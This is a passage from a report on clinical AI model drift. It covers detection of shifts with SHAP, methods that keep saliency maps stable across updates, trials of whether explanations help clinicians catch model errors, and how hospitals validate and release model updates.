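Each δ is the correction for one input. Training minimises the prediction error plus λ · Σ|δᵢ|, a penalty that sets many of the corrections to exactly zero. Inputs with nonzero corrections are those whose relationship with the outcome may have changed. Ordinary recalibration adjusts the risk scale for all patients together, while this method can also adjust it for patients with a particular condition.

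If the correction for respiratory failure is −0.7, the odds for patients with this condition are about half what the old model predicts, so a predicted risk of 60% becomes about 43%. Lyu and colleagues applied their method to COVID-19 data and found that respiratory failure was less strongly associated with hospitalisation after the Omicron variant appeared, a result they describe as consistent with medical research.

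A nonzero correction can also come from an error the model already made at the original hospital. If the model overestimated the risk from respiratory failure there, the correction would appear even if nothing had changed. A second version of the method therefore uses data from both hospitals to estimate the error they share, and attributes only the rest to the new hospital. A third version adds artificial copies of the inputs that have no link of their own to the outcome. If a real input does no better than its copy, the method leaves it out, which limits false discoveries. All three versions work best when only a few relationships have changed.

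### How the reference patients can create or hide a shift

Because SHAP values depend on the reference patients, two hospitals with different reference groups can get different values for the same patient from the same model. A doctor comparing the two explanations might wrongly conclude that the hospitals use different versions of the model.

The choice of reference group can also hide a real change. In the earlier example with swapped ranges, x₁ moved from between 0 and 1 to between 1 and 2. If staff use each period's own patients as the reference, the SHAP values for x₁ run from −0.5 to 0.5 in both periods, and the same happens with x₂, so the detector finds no shift. A hospital that monitors SHAP values therefore needs to keep the reference patients fixed.

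Even with a fixed reference group, a patient's SHAP values depend partly on how the model treats other people. Gajewski, Morzy and colleagues (2025) demonstrate this in *VARSHAP* with three groups of simulated patients. They changed the relationship between inputs and outcome for group C only, then explained the prediction for a patient at the centre of group A. The model's behaviour near that patient did not change, but the SHAP value of one input went from positive to negative.

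This happens because SHAP fills in left-out inputs with values from the reference patients, many of whom were in group C. The example changes the model for group C as well as the data, so it does not isolate the effect of choosing a different reference group. But it shows that a patient's SHAP value can change even if the model still treats similar patients the same way.

Gajewski and colleagues' alternative varies the inputs slightly around the patient's own values and measures how much the output varies. Its attributions stayed consistent in this example, but with a linear model they would be poor at detecting changes in the data. If the inputs vary independently, every patient gets the same attribution for a given input, so even the swapped ranges would not change the attributions.

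### False alarms and finding what to fix

When nothing has changed, a test's false-alarm rate depends mainly on its threshold, not on whether it compares inputs, predictions or SHAP values. Running more tests also raises the chance of a false alarm. If a hospital tests 40 unrelated inputs separately with a p-value threshold of 0.01, it will get at least one false alarm about a third of the time. Zafar and colleagues recommend an audit if any of four checks raises an alarm, which may catch more problems but also gives more chances for a false alarm.

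Many unwanted alarms come from real changes that do no harm, and the tests differ more in how they handle these.

| What the test compares | Alarm if an ignored input changes? | What staff learn from an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Each input separately | Yes | Which input changed |
| All inputs together | Yes | That the patients or records changed |
| Predictions | No | That the predicted risks changed |
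| SHAP values | No | Which inputs now contribute differently |

Monitoring SHAP values avoids false alarms about inputs the model ignores, but it can still raise them when inputs the model uses change harmlessly. According to *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance* (2024), Amazon and Google offer tools that track attributions and treat changes in them as a possible sign of worse performance. The paper warns that a shift in an important input may not affect performance, because the model may still predict well from the new values. Attributions can also change a lot after a small change in the inputs.

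None of the hospital studies measured how often attribution alarms were false or harmless. Mougan Navarro's comparisons don't measure this either, because they test how well a detector's score follows a growing shift. A hospital could estimate the rate by running the detector on data from past periods when the model remained accurate.

Testing a model's inputs can be enough to find a fault. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes a model that Clalit Health Services, an Israeli healthcare organisation, used to choose chronically ill patients for nursing follow-up. In mid-2023, input monitoring flagged a shift in results from the lactate dehydrogenase blood test. Staff traced the shift to a new testing kit that Clalit's laboratories had adopted that March. The paper implies that the effect on the risk scores was limited because the model did not rely heavily on this test. SHAP values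 could have helped staff judge how urgent the problem was, but they would still have needed to ask the laboratory what had changed.

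## Keeping a model's reasons stable during updates

The detectors in the previous section compare different patients while the model stays the same. Attributions can also change for the same patient when developers update the model. This is called explanation drift. It matters most when accuracy on old cases has not changed, because the usual tests then miss it.

### How accuracy can hold while the reasons change

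Suppose hospital A tests a pneumonia model on 100 X-rays with pneumonia and 100 without. The hospital's portable X-ray machines print "PORTABLE" in the corner of their images. Staff use these machines for patients too ill to leave their beds, so the word appears on 90 of the images with pneumonia and 10 of those without. The original model relies on cloudy patches in the lungs and classifies 180 of the 200 images correctly.

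The model then trains at hospital B, where the same word appears on almost every image with pneumonia, and learns to rely on the word alone. On A's old images, it still correctly classifies 90 patients with pneumonia and 90 without. Accuracy is 90% before and after, so backward transfer is zero. But if A starts to use portable machines for everyone, the updated model will diagnose pneumonia in every patient. The flip rate might have revealed a problem, since the two versions could disagree on up to 20% of the images, but it would not have shown why they disagreed.

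To measure drift directly, developers can run both versions on the same N images and compare the saliency maps:

Drift = (1/N) · Σ |new map for image i − old map for image i|,

where the bars stand for the sum of the absolute differences over all cells of the map. If a simplified map has a value of 0.8 for the lungs and 0.1 for the corner before the update, and 0.2 and 0.7 after it, the drift for that image is 0.6 + 0.6, or 1.2.

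Some drift in a model's reasons is harmless. If two blood tests carry the same information, one version of a model may rely mostly on the first and the next version on the second, with nearly identical predictions. Developers can estimate how much drift to expect by training several versions on the same data with different random seeds. They can also check for harmful drift by erasing the word "PORTABLE" from the old images and running both versions again. In the example, the original model's predictions would stay the same, while the updated model would classify every patient as healthy.

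### Storing saliency maps with replayed images

Ebrahimi, Petryk and colleagues (2020), in *Remembering for the Right Reasons*, proposed training a model to avoid drift. Their method, RRR, adds one step to replay. When the model finishes a task, the developers store some of its training images along with the model's saliency maps for them. During later training, the loss includes a penalty for departing from those maps:

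L = L_task + average over stored images of |current map − stored map|.

In the example, the change from 0.8 and 0.1 to 0.2 and 0.7 would add 1.2 to the loss for that image, so training would favour parameters that keep the model relying on the lungs. A Grad-CAM map from ResNet-18, the network in most of their tests, has 7 × 7 cells and takes up only 196 bytes. The privacy risk is at least as high as in ordinary replay, because the developers still have to keep the images.

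Ebrahimi and colleagues tested RRR on everyday photographs, with new classes arriving in each task. They report that it raised accuracy by an average of 2% to 4% on CIFAR100 and 3% to 6% on ImageNet100, which has larger images. The gain at the end of training was sometimes smaller. When they added RRR to plain replay on CIFAR100, split into ten tasks, final accuracy rose from 38.1% to 39.1%, which is within the variation between runs. On ImageNet100, it rose from 50.1% to 55.1%.

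They also used photographs of birds to check whether the brightest point of each map fell on the bird. The table gives the percentage of maps that passed after the last of 11 tasks, and the average change since the model learned each task. TOPIC is a method for learning new classes from a few examples.

| Method | Brightest point on the bird | Change since learning |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | 54.0% | −17.4 points |
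| Replay with RRR | 58.5% | −15.6 points |
| TOPIC | 72.7% | −0.9 points |
| TOPIC with RRR | 74.2% | −2.1 points |

RRR improved the final maps in both cases, mostly because the maps were already better just after the model learned each task. With replay, the two columns imply that this early improvement accounted for about 2.9 of the 4.5 points gained. With TOPIC, the maps also started out better, but they then drifted more than they did without RRR. This is moderate evidence that the penalty leads to better-placed maps, and weak evidence that it keeps them stable.

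Explanations can also help locate forgetting inside a network. Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining How Deep Neural Networks Forget by Deep Visualization*, compared maps from the five blocks of layers in a photo-captioning network before and after it learned new classes. The overlap dropped most sharply at the third block, so they froze the blocks before it. A measure of caption quality on the old classes rose from 4.9 to 9.5, but distillation reached 9.7 without maps.

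### Why a stored map can preserve a shortcut

RRR treats the old map as correct. Suppose the model already relied on the word "PORTABLE" at hospital A, so the stored map has 0.2 for the lungs and 0.7 for the corner. If hospital B's images lack the word, training there could teach the model to rely on the lungs instead. RRR would add 1.2 to the loss for this improvement, the same as for the harmful change in the other direction.

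Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein (2026), in *Semantic Concept Steering Breaks the Explanation Drift Loop in Continual Learning*, call this problem a self-referential drift loop. The loop affects any method that takes its targets from the model's own maps, however good the maps are. The objection is logically sound, and distillation has the same weakness with wrong predictions. It is less clear how much harm the loop does in practice. Their tests of shortcut reliance compare RRR with other specialised methods but not with plain replay, so the results can't show whether storing the maps made the shortcuts worse.

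Keeping the map stable also doesn't guarantee that the reason stays the same. A model could switch from relying on a cloudy patch to relying on a scanner's texture within the same cell of a coarse map and incur almost no penalty. *Segmentation-Free 3D Deep Learning for CT-Based Chronic Rhinosinusitis Classification* notes that maps can differ substantially between networks trained for the same task. A hospital that changes to a new type of network may therefore have no suitable old map to preserve.

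### Choosing the target regions independently of the model

Elisha and colleagues replace the stored map with a target that does not depend on the model. Their method, C³L, first asks a language model for visual features that distinguish each class, such as "curved beak" for a bird. A separate program, SAM 3, then outlines those features in each stored image. The outlined area is the concept region, and everything else is background. The training loss is

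L = L_task + λ₁ · L_concept + λ₂ · L_stab.

The concept term rewards high values inside the concept region. Apart from a scaling factor, it is

L_concept = −Σ ln S(i), summed over the cells i in the concept region,

where S(i) is the map's value in cell i, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. If the lungs are the concept region, a value of 0.8 there costs 0.22 and a value of 0.2 costs 1.61. A model that shifts from the printed word to the lungs therefore lowers this term, whatever its old map looked like.

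The stability term compares the background of the current map with the background of a stored one:

L_stab = 1 − cosine similarity(current background, stored background).

Cosine similarity ignores overall size, so the whole background can fade without a penalty, but changing its pattern incurs one. Suppose the stored background has 0.6 for the printed word and 0.2 for the shoulders. Halving both incurs no penalty. If the model stops relying on the word while the shoulders stay at 0.2, the penalty is 0.68, even though a hospital would want this correction. Elisha and colleagues acknowledge that C³L weakens background shortcuts already present when the map is stored, but does not fully remove them.

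Nothing in the loss directly lowers the background values, so the method depends on what they call crowding out. They make their maps with layer-wise relevance propagation, in which the values add up to roughly the model's score for the class. If the score stays the same and the concept region's share grows, the background's share has to shrink. During training on ten groups of bird species, the concept region's share for the first group rose from 52% to 72%, and the background's fell from 46% to 28%.

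The researchers describe crowding out as a hypothesis because the values only approximately add up to the score, some are negative, and the loss uses rescaled maps. The measurement fits the hypothesis but is not a strong test of it, because the two shares add up to nearly 100%, so one must fall as the other rises. The researchers also did not track the same shares in a model trained without the concept term.

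#### What the benchmarks measured

The main tests used five collections of everyday images, again with new classes in each task. The table gives results for ResNet-18 on 200 bird species split into ten tasks. Forgetting is the average drop from a task's best accuracy to its final accuracy.

| Method | Final accuracy | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| EWC | 55.2% | 22.3 points |
| Plain replay | 64.3% | 14.3 points |
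| RRR | 72.2% | 9.1 points |
| RRR with C³L's type of map | 73.3% | 8.4 points |
| C³L | 79.7% | 5.3 points |
| C³L, concept term on all training images | 83.9% | 4.8 points |
| Training on all species together | 83.0% | – |

C³L did much better than RRR, and the type of map accounts for only about one point of the difference. But C³L also receives outlines showing where each species' distinctive features are. The version that used them on every training image did slightly better than joint training, which had all the photographs but no outlines. The outlines must therefore help the model learn the classes in the first place, so the gain over RRR doesn't come only from better protection against drift.

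In one control, the researchers replaced the language model and SAM 3 with human-drawn outlines of object parts. C³L reached 58.8%, compared with 51.3% for RRR. C³L can therefore work without those two programs, but the comparison was uneven because RRR still had no outlines.

C³L also worked without stored images in another test with a different network. A version that applied the concept term only to new images and penalised background values directly reached 80.9% on the birds, compared with 70.9% for plain replay. This would help hospitals that can't share patient images.

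### Whether the results transfer to hospitals

Hospital updates usually keep the same diagnoses but change the source of the images. Elisha and colleagues instead tested updates that add classes while the image source stays the same, and they list changes of source as future work. Adding classes causes severe forgetting because each new class competes with the old ones for the model's predictions. When the diagnoses stay the same, C³L may have less forgetting to prevent and so may improve accuracy less. The case for using it in hospitals therefore depends more on whether it prevents shortcuts.

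One of their tests did use medical images, from Fitzpatrick17k, which contains 16,577 photographs of 114 skin conditions. About 47% show the lightest two of six skin types, and 13% show the darkest two. C³L's accuracy was 60.5%, compared with 58.1% for BiasPruner, a method designed to reduce reliance on shortcuts, and 38.7% for RRR. The researchers treat higher accuracy here as a sign that the model relies less on skin tone. But they report only overall accuracy, not accuracy for each skin type, and a model could raise the overall figure by improving on light skin alone. Outlining the affected skin also can't separate the disease from skin tone, because both are visible in the same place.

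A limited search of PubMed and preprints since 2025 found no test of RRR or C³L on a model updated from one hospital to another. Researchers are developing other methods for such updates. *UniPrompt-CL* (Oh and Shin, 2025) adds a few learned inputs for each new hospital or device, and *FGCARL* (2026) protects important parameters in programs that outline structures in medical images. Measuring explanation drift in experiments like these would show how often it occurs between hospitals, which is worth knowing before adding a penalty to prevent it.

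C³L would also need better outlines for many diagnoses. SAM 3 often missed or poorly outlined features that covered less than 2% of the image. On an X-ray 35 cm square, 2% is the area of a circle 5.6 cm across, while a lung nodule is at most 3 cm across. Radiologists could draw the outlines, but each hospital would have to pay for them. Images of healthy patients also contain no disease to outline. The whole lungs could be used as the concept region, but in the everyday images, outlining whole objects worked less well than outlining their parts, and outlining the lungs would not exclude shortcuts inside them.

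### When a model's reasons should change

Sometimes an update should change what a model relies on. Suppose a hospital replaces its troponin test with a more sensitive one. If the new results go into a new field, the model should learn to use that field for new patients. A penalty for changing the attributions on old patients' records need not prevent this, because those records contain only the old test. If the laboratory instead puts the new results in the old field, in units a thousand times smaller, a value of 40 that once meant severe heart damage may now be only slightly raised. The model can't interpret both results correctly unless its input also identifies the test, and a penalty that preserves the old attributions would push it towards the outdated interpretation.

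Si and Qin (2026), in *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift*, trained networks on sequences of tasks and tracked their internal responses to a fixed set of inputs. A method that strongly anchored the parameters nearly froze these responses, and the researchers conclude that suppressing such drift can restrict future learning. Internal responses are not attributions, but a strict penalty on changes in attributions could restrict learning in a similar way.

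Before an update, developers can write down which attributions they expect to change and why. With the new troponin test, they would expect changes for troponin but not for an X-ray's printed markers. They could then exempt troponin from the penalty and investigate any other large change. For example, they could edit that input and test the model at a hospital that supplied no training data.

Developers can't always tell from medical knowledge alone whether an update should change a model's reasons. Albumin, for example, had opposite effects on the predicted risk of death in the intensive-care models from Boston and Dresden. A Boston model updated on Dresden's records might predict deaths there more accurately by reversing its albumin effect, even though medical research supports the original effect. If the reversal comes from how Dresden selects patients for the test, it could improve predictions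 until that practice changes. The developers would need to find out why the Dresden records differ before deciding whether to keep the reversal.

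## Whether explanations help clinicians catch a model's errors

A clinician sees one prediction and one explanation at a time, usually with other patients waiting, while developers have time to compare a model's attributions before and after an update across thousands of patients. Yet a common argument for explainable clinical AI is that when a model is used on patients unlike those it was trained on, clinicians who see its explanations will reject its bad advice and keep following its good advice.

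### How trust can rise while safety falls

Appropriate reliance means following a model's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Over-reliance means following wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* describes a randomised test in which both errors occurred. Doctors assessed videos of Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer. They disregarded correct guidance in 16% of cases, and after AI assistance they changed 9% of their initially correct assessments to incorrect ones.

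Suppose a model gives yes-or-no diagnoses, so a clinician who rejects wrong advice gets the diagnosis right. Suppose also that explanations raise the share of correct advice clinicians follow from 70% to 80%, and the share of wrong advice they follow from 40% to 60%. In this example, the model is right for 80 of 100 patients at its original hospital but only 50 of 100 at a new one.

| | Advice followed | Wrong advice rejected | Correct final diagnoses |
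|---|---|---|---|
| Original hospital, no explanations | 64 | 12 of 20 | 68 |
| Original hospital, explanations | 76 | 8 of 20 | 72 |
| New hospital, no explanations | 55 | 30 of 50 | 65 |
| New hospital, explanations | 70 | 20 of 50 | 60 |

With explanations, clinicians follow more of the model's advice at both hospitals, and a survey would probably find that they trust the model more. But the explanations improve diagnosis at the original hospital and worsen it at the new one. At these rates, explanations do more good than harm only if the model is right for more than two thirds of patients.

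To show whether explanations help clinicians catch a model's errors, an experiment has to report results for correct and wrong advice separately. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* found a benefit but included only cases where the advice was correct, so it can't show whether explanations would have helped clinicians reject a wrong diagnosis.

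### A model that diagnosed pneumonia from age

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues ran a more demanding test in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (JAMA, 2023). According to The Hospitalist, they recruited hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states, and randomly assigned 226 to see explanations and 231 to see none. Each participant read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

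A model rated the likelihood of each disease from the patient's chest X-ray. The researchers also used models they had deliberately biased, including one that gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. The explanations were heatmaps (saliency maps laid over the X-ray). Without help from a model, the clinicians' accuracy was about 73%.

| Help from the model | Change in accuracy |
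|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with heatmaps | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heatmaps | −9.1 points |

Healthcare Dive reports that the heatmaps' 2.3-point benefit with the biased model was not statistically significant. Even if the benefit was real, it restored only about a fifth of the accuracy the clinicians had lost.

The clinicians had an unusually good chance to spot the fault. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the biased model's heatmaps highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density. Jabbour says a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it communicates. Someone who sees a highlighted collarbone needs to know that the colour marks what influenced the output, and that this part of the image provides little information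 about pneumonia.

Heatmaps would probably help even less with shortcuts inside the lungs, where the highlighted area looks medically sound. However, the clinicians read short case descriptions and could not examine the patient or order another test, either of which might have exposed the wrong diagnosis.

### Two experiments in which heatmaps helped

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports larger benefits from two randomised experiments. In one, 48 factory workers looked for defects in circuit boards. In the other, 113 radiologists looked for lung lesions on chest X-rays. Everyone saw a score from an AI system, and half also saw a heatmap. The table adds results from *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment with explanations in ordinary language. Each cell gives the share without explanations, then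 with them.

| Participants and explanation | Correct advice followed | Wrong advice overruled |
|---|---|---|
| Factory workers, heatmaps | 93.5%, 98.6% | 86.4%, 96.9% |
| Radiologists, heatmaps | 72.4%, 82.1% | 57.7%, 50.8% |
| *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, written explanations | 69.9%, 74.6% | 40.0%, 37.7% |

The factory workers followed more of the correct advice and caught more of the errors, as explanations are meant to help people do. The radiologists also became more accurate, but not by catching errors. Their balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was 83.8% with heatmaps and 79.1% without (95% confidence interval for the difference, 1.1 to 8.3 points). Both groups of radiologists found 90.4% of the lesions, so the gain came entirely from fewer false alarms, and specificity must have risen from about 68% to 77%.

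The AI system's accuracy figures imply that it was wrong on only five of the 50 X-rays. The fall in how often clinicians overruled its errors, from 57.7% to 50.8%, therefore depends on very few images and may be chance. If both rates stayed the same at another hospital, heatmaps would still raise overall accuracy as long as the system was right on at least 42% of images. That is reassuring about the total number of errors, but overall accuracy counts a missed lesion and a false alarm as equally bad. There is also little reason to expect the rates to stay the same on unfamiliar images.

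A likely reason the factory workers did better than the radiologists is that a circuit-board heatmap points to a spot where the user can see whether a component is missing, while a radiologist who looks at a highlighted patch of lung still has to decide whether it is a lesion. Experience and training don't explain the difference, because both groups averaged more than 13 years in their jobs and took only a short tutorial. Even people recruited online with no factory experience improved by 6.3 points on the circuit boards, compared with 7.7 for the workers.

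The written explanations had a similar effect to the radiologists' heatmaps. Participants followed correct advice more often but were no better at overruling wrong advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* cautions that this does not show that participants got better at telling correct advice from wrong advice, because the effect on following advice did not differ measurably between the two.

### When an explanation looks like evidence

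Citations should be easier to check than heatmaps, since a doctor can read the source. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, using CORA, a language-model system that answers dermatology questions and cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 questions alone, then saw CORA's answer and sources. They judged whether each source supported the answer and could then change their own.

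Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 correct ones. The next table covers only the cases where CORA's advice could have improved or worsened a physician's answer.

| | No citation seemed to support CORA | At least one did |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: adopted CORA's answer | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 93 of 121 (76.9%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: kept own answer | 23 of 25 (92.0%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |

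The physicians had reason to give weight to the citations, since CORA was right on 92.9% of questions where most raters found a supporting source and 65.8% of the others. But when a source seemed to support a wrong answer, physicians gave up their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases.

The study doesn't show that the citations caused this. Every physician saw them, so there was no comparison group, and a physician already persuaded by an answer may judge its sources more generously. The lower row is also based on only 48 decisions. Still, asking physicians to inspect the sources was not enough to protect them.

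Confidence scores can have a similar effect. Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, tested 28 healthcare professionals on breast cancer diagnosis. High confidence scores increased trust but led to over-reliance and lower accuracy. Low scores made participants slower and more cautious. Over-reliance is a particular concern at a new hospital, where the model may be poorly calibrated.

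### What the wider evidence shows

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. The table counts only studies that measured an outcome directly.

| Outcome | Studies | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
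| Decisions and accuracy | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Safety, or resisting wrong advice | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Most of the evidence therefore concerns outcomes that can improve even when clinicians catch fewer errors. The studies were also small, with a median of 10 clinicians, and the reviewers rated only eight at low risk of bias.

The count of positive results for decisions probably overstates the benefit of explanations too. In one of the positive studies, the AI's predictions alone raised 35 neurosurgeons' accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding saliency maps raised it to 88.5%, but that further gain was not significant. In the review's only real-time hospital test, 45 emergency physicians did not change their diagnoses after seeing predictions with Grad-CAM heatmaps.

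In one study, clinicians accepted 86% of the predictions that the researchers had chosen because they were wrong. Both positive results came from systems designed to make agreement harder, for example by presenting contrasting explanations. *AI interventions as hypothesis cues* suggests that ordinary explanations might fail because they can direct attention to evidence that fits the model's answer, so the user searches less for evidence against it. It also cites research in which people relied less on wrong advice if they had to make their own judgement first. Answering first may help, but CORA's physicians did so and many still abandoned correct answers.

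*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, describes a more favourable study that tested correct and incorrect recommendations and found that explanations improved overall performance. That measure combined following correct advice with rejecting wrong advice, so it can rise even if participants reject wrong advice less often, as in the example with two hospitals. The review also lists this study among those that found over-reliance or a related bias.

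Clinicians' opinions of explanations are a poor substitute for measurements of their behaviour. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, tracked the gaze of 19 intensive-care physicians as they prescribed fluids and a blood-pressure drug for a simulated patient. A screen showed a safe or unsafe recommendation along with four kinds of explanation. Physicians fixed their gaze on the screen more often when the advice was unsafe (962 times against 704), but almost all of the increase went to the recommendation. They fixed their gaze on each explanation an average of 94 times when the advice was unsafe and 75 times when it was safe, and the study was too small to establish whether that difference was real. Physicians' opinions of how useful an explanation was did not correlate with how much they looked at it.

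### The dispute over explaining individual cases

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021) that explanations of individual predictions give false reassurance, and called for relying on thorough validation instead. *To explain or not to explain?* adds that clinicians may mistake a correlation for a cause. For example, a doctor who sees that low albumin raised a patient's predicted risk of death might conclude that giving albumin would make the patient less likely to die.

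The experiments mostly support the critics' view of what happens at the bedside. A senior doctor quoted in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* shows how an explanation can reassure a clinician: "If it's a plausible explanation, then obviously I would have to rethink". Rethinking is sensible if plausible explanations usually accompany correct advice, but a model can give a plausible explanation for a wrong answer.

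Validation, though, has a gap in the cases where this claim matters. A validation study doesn't establish how well a model will perform on a patient unlike any in the study, or on next year's patients after the laboratory has changed a test.

Defenders of explanations also point to uses that don't rely on a busy clinician noticing a fault. *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* recommends checking whether features such as age or race disproportionately influence predictions across all patients, and comparing the main contributors to correct and incorrect predictions. Researchers found the text markers in the COVID-19 models and the conflicting oxygen records in Dresden and Boston in a similar way. The case for explanations is strongest in this kind of audit, because auditors can examine many patients, edit the inputs and test their suspicions.

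Explanations can also give doctors a way to challenge a prediction. If a high risk score depends mainly on a potassium reading that looks impossible, a doctor can repeat the blood test. As with the circuit boards, the explanation points to something the user can check without trusting the model. None of the experiments above tested this use, so its value in practice is unknown.

Some defenders prefer readable models, such as the additive models in the Dresden study, because they need no separate explanation that might be unfaithful. This solves a real problem, but unfaithful explanations probably weren't why Jabbour's clinicians followed a biased model. The heatmaps they saw seem to have shown correctly that the model relied on signs of age. A readable curve can also mislead, as Boston's albumin curve would have done in Dresden.

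An experiment could settle much of the dispute over whether explanations help clinicians catch a model's errors. It would use a real model at a hospital where the model makes more errors, and randomly assign clinicians to four groups. One group would see only the model's advice. The second would also see the true explanation, the third would see the advice with a scrambled explanation, and the fourth would see the advice with a plain warning whenever the model had not been validated on similar patients. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* used scrambled explanations, shuffling the contributions of different features in 10 cases without telling the doctors.

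If clinicians rejected more wrong advice with the true explanation than with the scrambled one, the explanation's content would matter. If the plain warning worked just as well, hospitals could use that instead. To detect a rise from 50% to 60% in the share of wrong advice rejected, the experiment would need nearly 400 decisions about wrong advice in each group, even if the decisions were independent. Senoner and colleagues had about 280 per group.

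### What clinicians need to know after an update

Clinicians learn from experience when to doubt a model, and an update can make that experience misleading. Suppose a sepsis model raises 50 alerts a month on surgical wards and 50 on other wards, and 5 of the surgical alerts and 20 of the others are correct. A nurse who can answer only half of the alerts promptly learns to put the other wards first. An update reverses the pattern, so that 20 of the surgical alerts and 5 of the others are correct. The model's positive predictive value is still 25%, but if the nurse keeps putting the other wards first, she promptly answers only 5 of the 25 correct alerts instead of 20.

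The update notice should tell her that surgical alerts have become more reliable and the others less so, because knowing only that the model has been updated would not help her much. The developers could find these changes before release by counting prediction flips and errors separately for each ward. The notice should also identify any groups of patients on whom nobody has tested the new version, since clinicians won't necessarily assume that such gaps exist. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* suggests that most of its participants probably believed an AI system was validated, although they had not been told whether it was.

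*Reducing misdiagnosis in AI-driven medical diagnostics* suggests telling patients, for example, that a system is 97% accurate overall but may be less reliable for people over 75. It also proposes noting the model's version in each patient's record, which would let a hospital find everyone affected if a version later proved faulty.

There is little evidence on which notices work. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* treats the question as unresolved and says the right level of detail will probably depend on the use. It gives the example of an American surgical risk calculator that displays a banner about recent updates. It also recommends two-way communication, because users may notice a failing model before monitoring detects the problem. Michigan's pause of its sepsis alerts began with such feedback from nurses.

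Most experiments on how users respond to system updates come from outside medicine. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) summarises several. In one, users often kept their trust in a system even when an update had made it worse. In another, just telling users about an update could help restore their trust after a failure. In a hospital, that restored trust is useful only if the update fixed the problem. In a third, changes in a system's explanations altered how accurate and consistent users thought it was. Harmless changes in explanations might therefore make clinicians doubt a model that is as accurate as before.

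Hospitals shouldn't count on clinicians to discover a bad update by themselves. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* found that physicians struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI system's suggestions. A hospital with many wards could test whether detailed notices help by giving some wards a general announcement of the update and others a list of the affected and untested patient groups. It could then compare how often staff in the two sets of wards rejected wrong advice, and how often they rejected correct advice, for patients in those groups.

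## How regulators and hospitals control changes to a deployed model

Clinicians can't reliably spot a bad update at the bedside, so someone has to check each update before release and be able to undo it afterwards. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* recommends treating every update as a formal change, with preset validation criteria, documented approval and a way to suspend the system or return to the old version. Regulators also decide whether the manufacturer may release the new version without asking them again.

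### From frozen data to a candidate version

Suppose a sepsis model runs at hospitals A, B and C, and its developers want to add hospital D. They first write down the purpose of the update and the results that would stop it. Then they save an exact copy of the records, labels and processing code so that others can reproduce the candidate version. They keep test patients from all four hospitals out of the training data.

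Tests on patients from hospitals A, B and C show whether the update has reduced the model's performance there, and tests on patients from hospital D show whether it achieves its purpose. The developers also count new errors in each patient group. Fixed test sets let developers compare versions, but they become less reliable over time. If developers try 20 candidates on the same patients and keep the best, part of its lead will be luck, so the final test needs patients whose data nobody has used before. Test sets also gradually stop resembling current patients, which is a reason to add recent patients.

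Even a small change can have effects its developers didn't expect. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) describes a rule that every new version of Hyperscribe, an AI agent inside an electronic health record, must go through the full set of tests before deployment, whatever prompted the change.

### When the average improves but one hospital falls below its limit

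Suppose the developers require the sepsis model to find at least 75% of cases at every hospital. The following results are invented.

| Hospital | Sepsis cases in test set | Found by current version | Found by candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 320 (80%) | 328 (82%) |
| B | 400 | 312 (78%) | 336 (84%) |
| C | 100 | 79 (79%) | 71 (71%) |
| D (new) | 300 | 198 (66%) | 243 (81%) |
| All | 1,200 | 909 (75.8%) | 978 (81.5%) |

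The candidate finds 69 more cases overall but 8 fewer at C, where it falls below the limit. With 100 cases at C, the 95% interval for the share it finds there runs from about 62% to 80%, so the true share could be above 75%. Comparing the two versions patient by patient is more informative. If the candidate missed 12 cases that the current version found, and found 4 that the current version missed, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 8% of the time. The preset rule blocks the candidate's release at C, even though this result doesn't prove it is worse there.

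A stricter rule could require the whole interval to lie above 75%. At C, this would also reject the current version, because its interval runs from about 71% to 87%. A model that finds 79% of cases would need about 400 test cases to pass. Small hospitals may therefore have to choose between a weak test and one that rejects even good models.

The developers should next check whether the alert threshold explains the lower sensitivity at C. If the candidate still ranks C's patients well but gives them lower scores, a lower threshold there could restore sensitivity. If the ranking has worsened, the developers could release the candidate at A, B and D and keep C on the current version while they collect more cases from C. Either solution leaves the hospitals with different settings or versions, and the manufacturer needs to know whether its authorisation allows that.

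### Silent trials, staged release and rollback

In a silent trial, the candidate model runs on live patient data, and the software stores its predictions without showing them to staff. This can reveal problems that tests on stored records miss, such as a laboratory result that arrives an hour after the prediction is due. Staff continue to use the current version, so a faulty candidate can't harm anyone through its advice.

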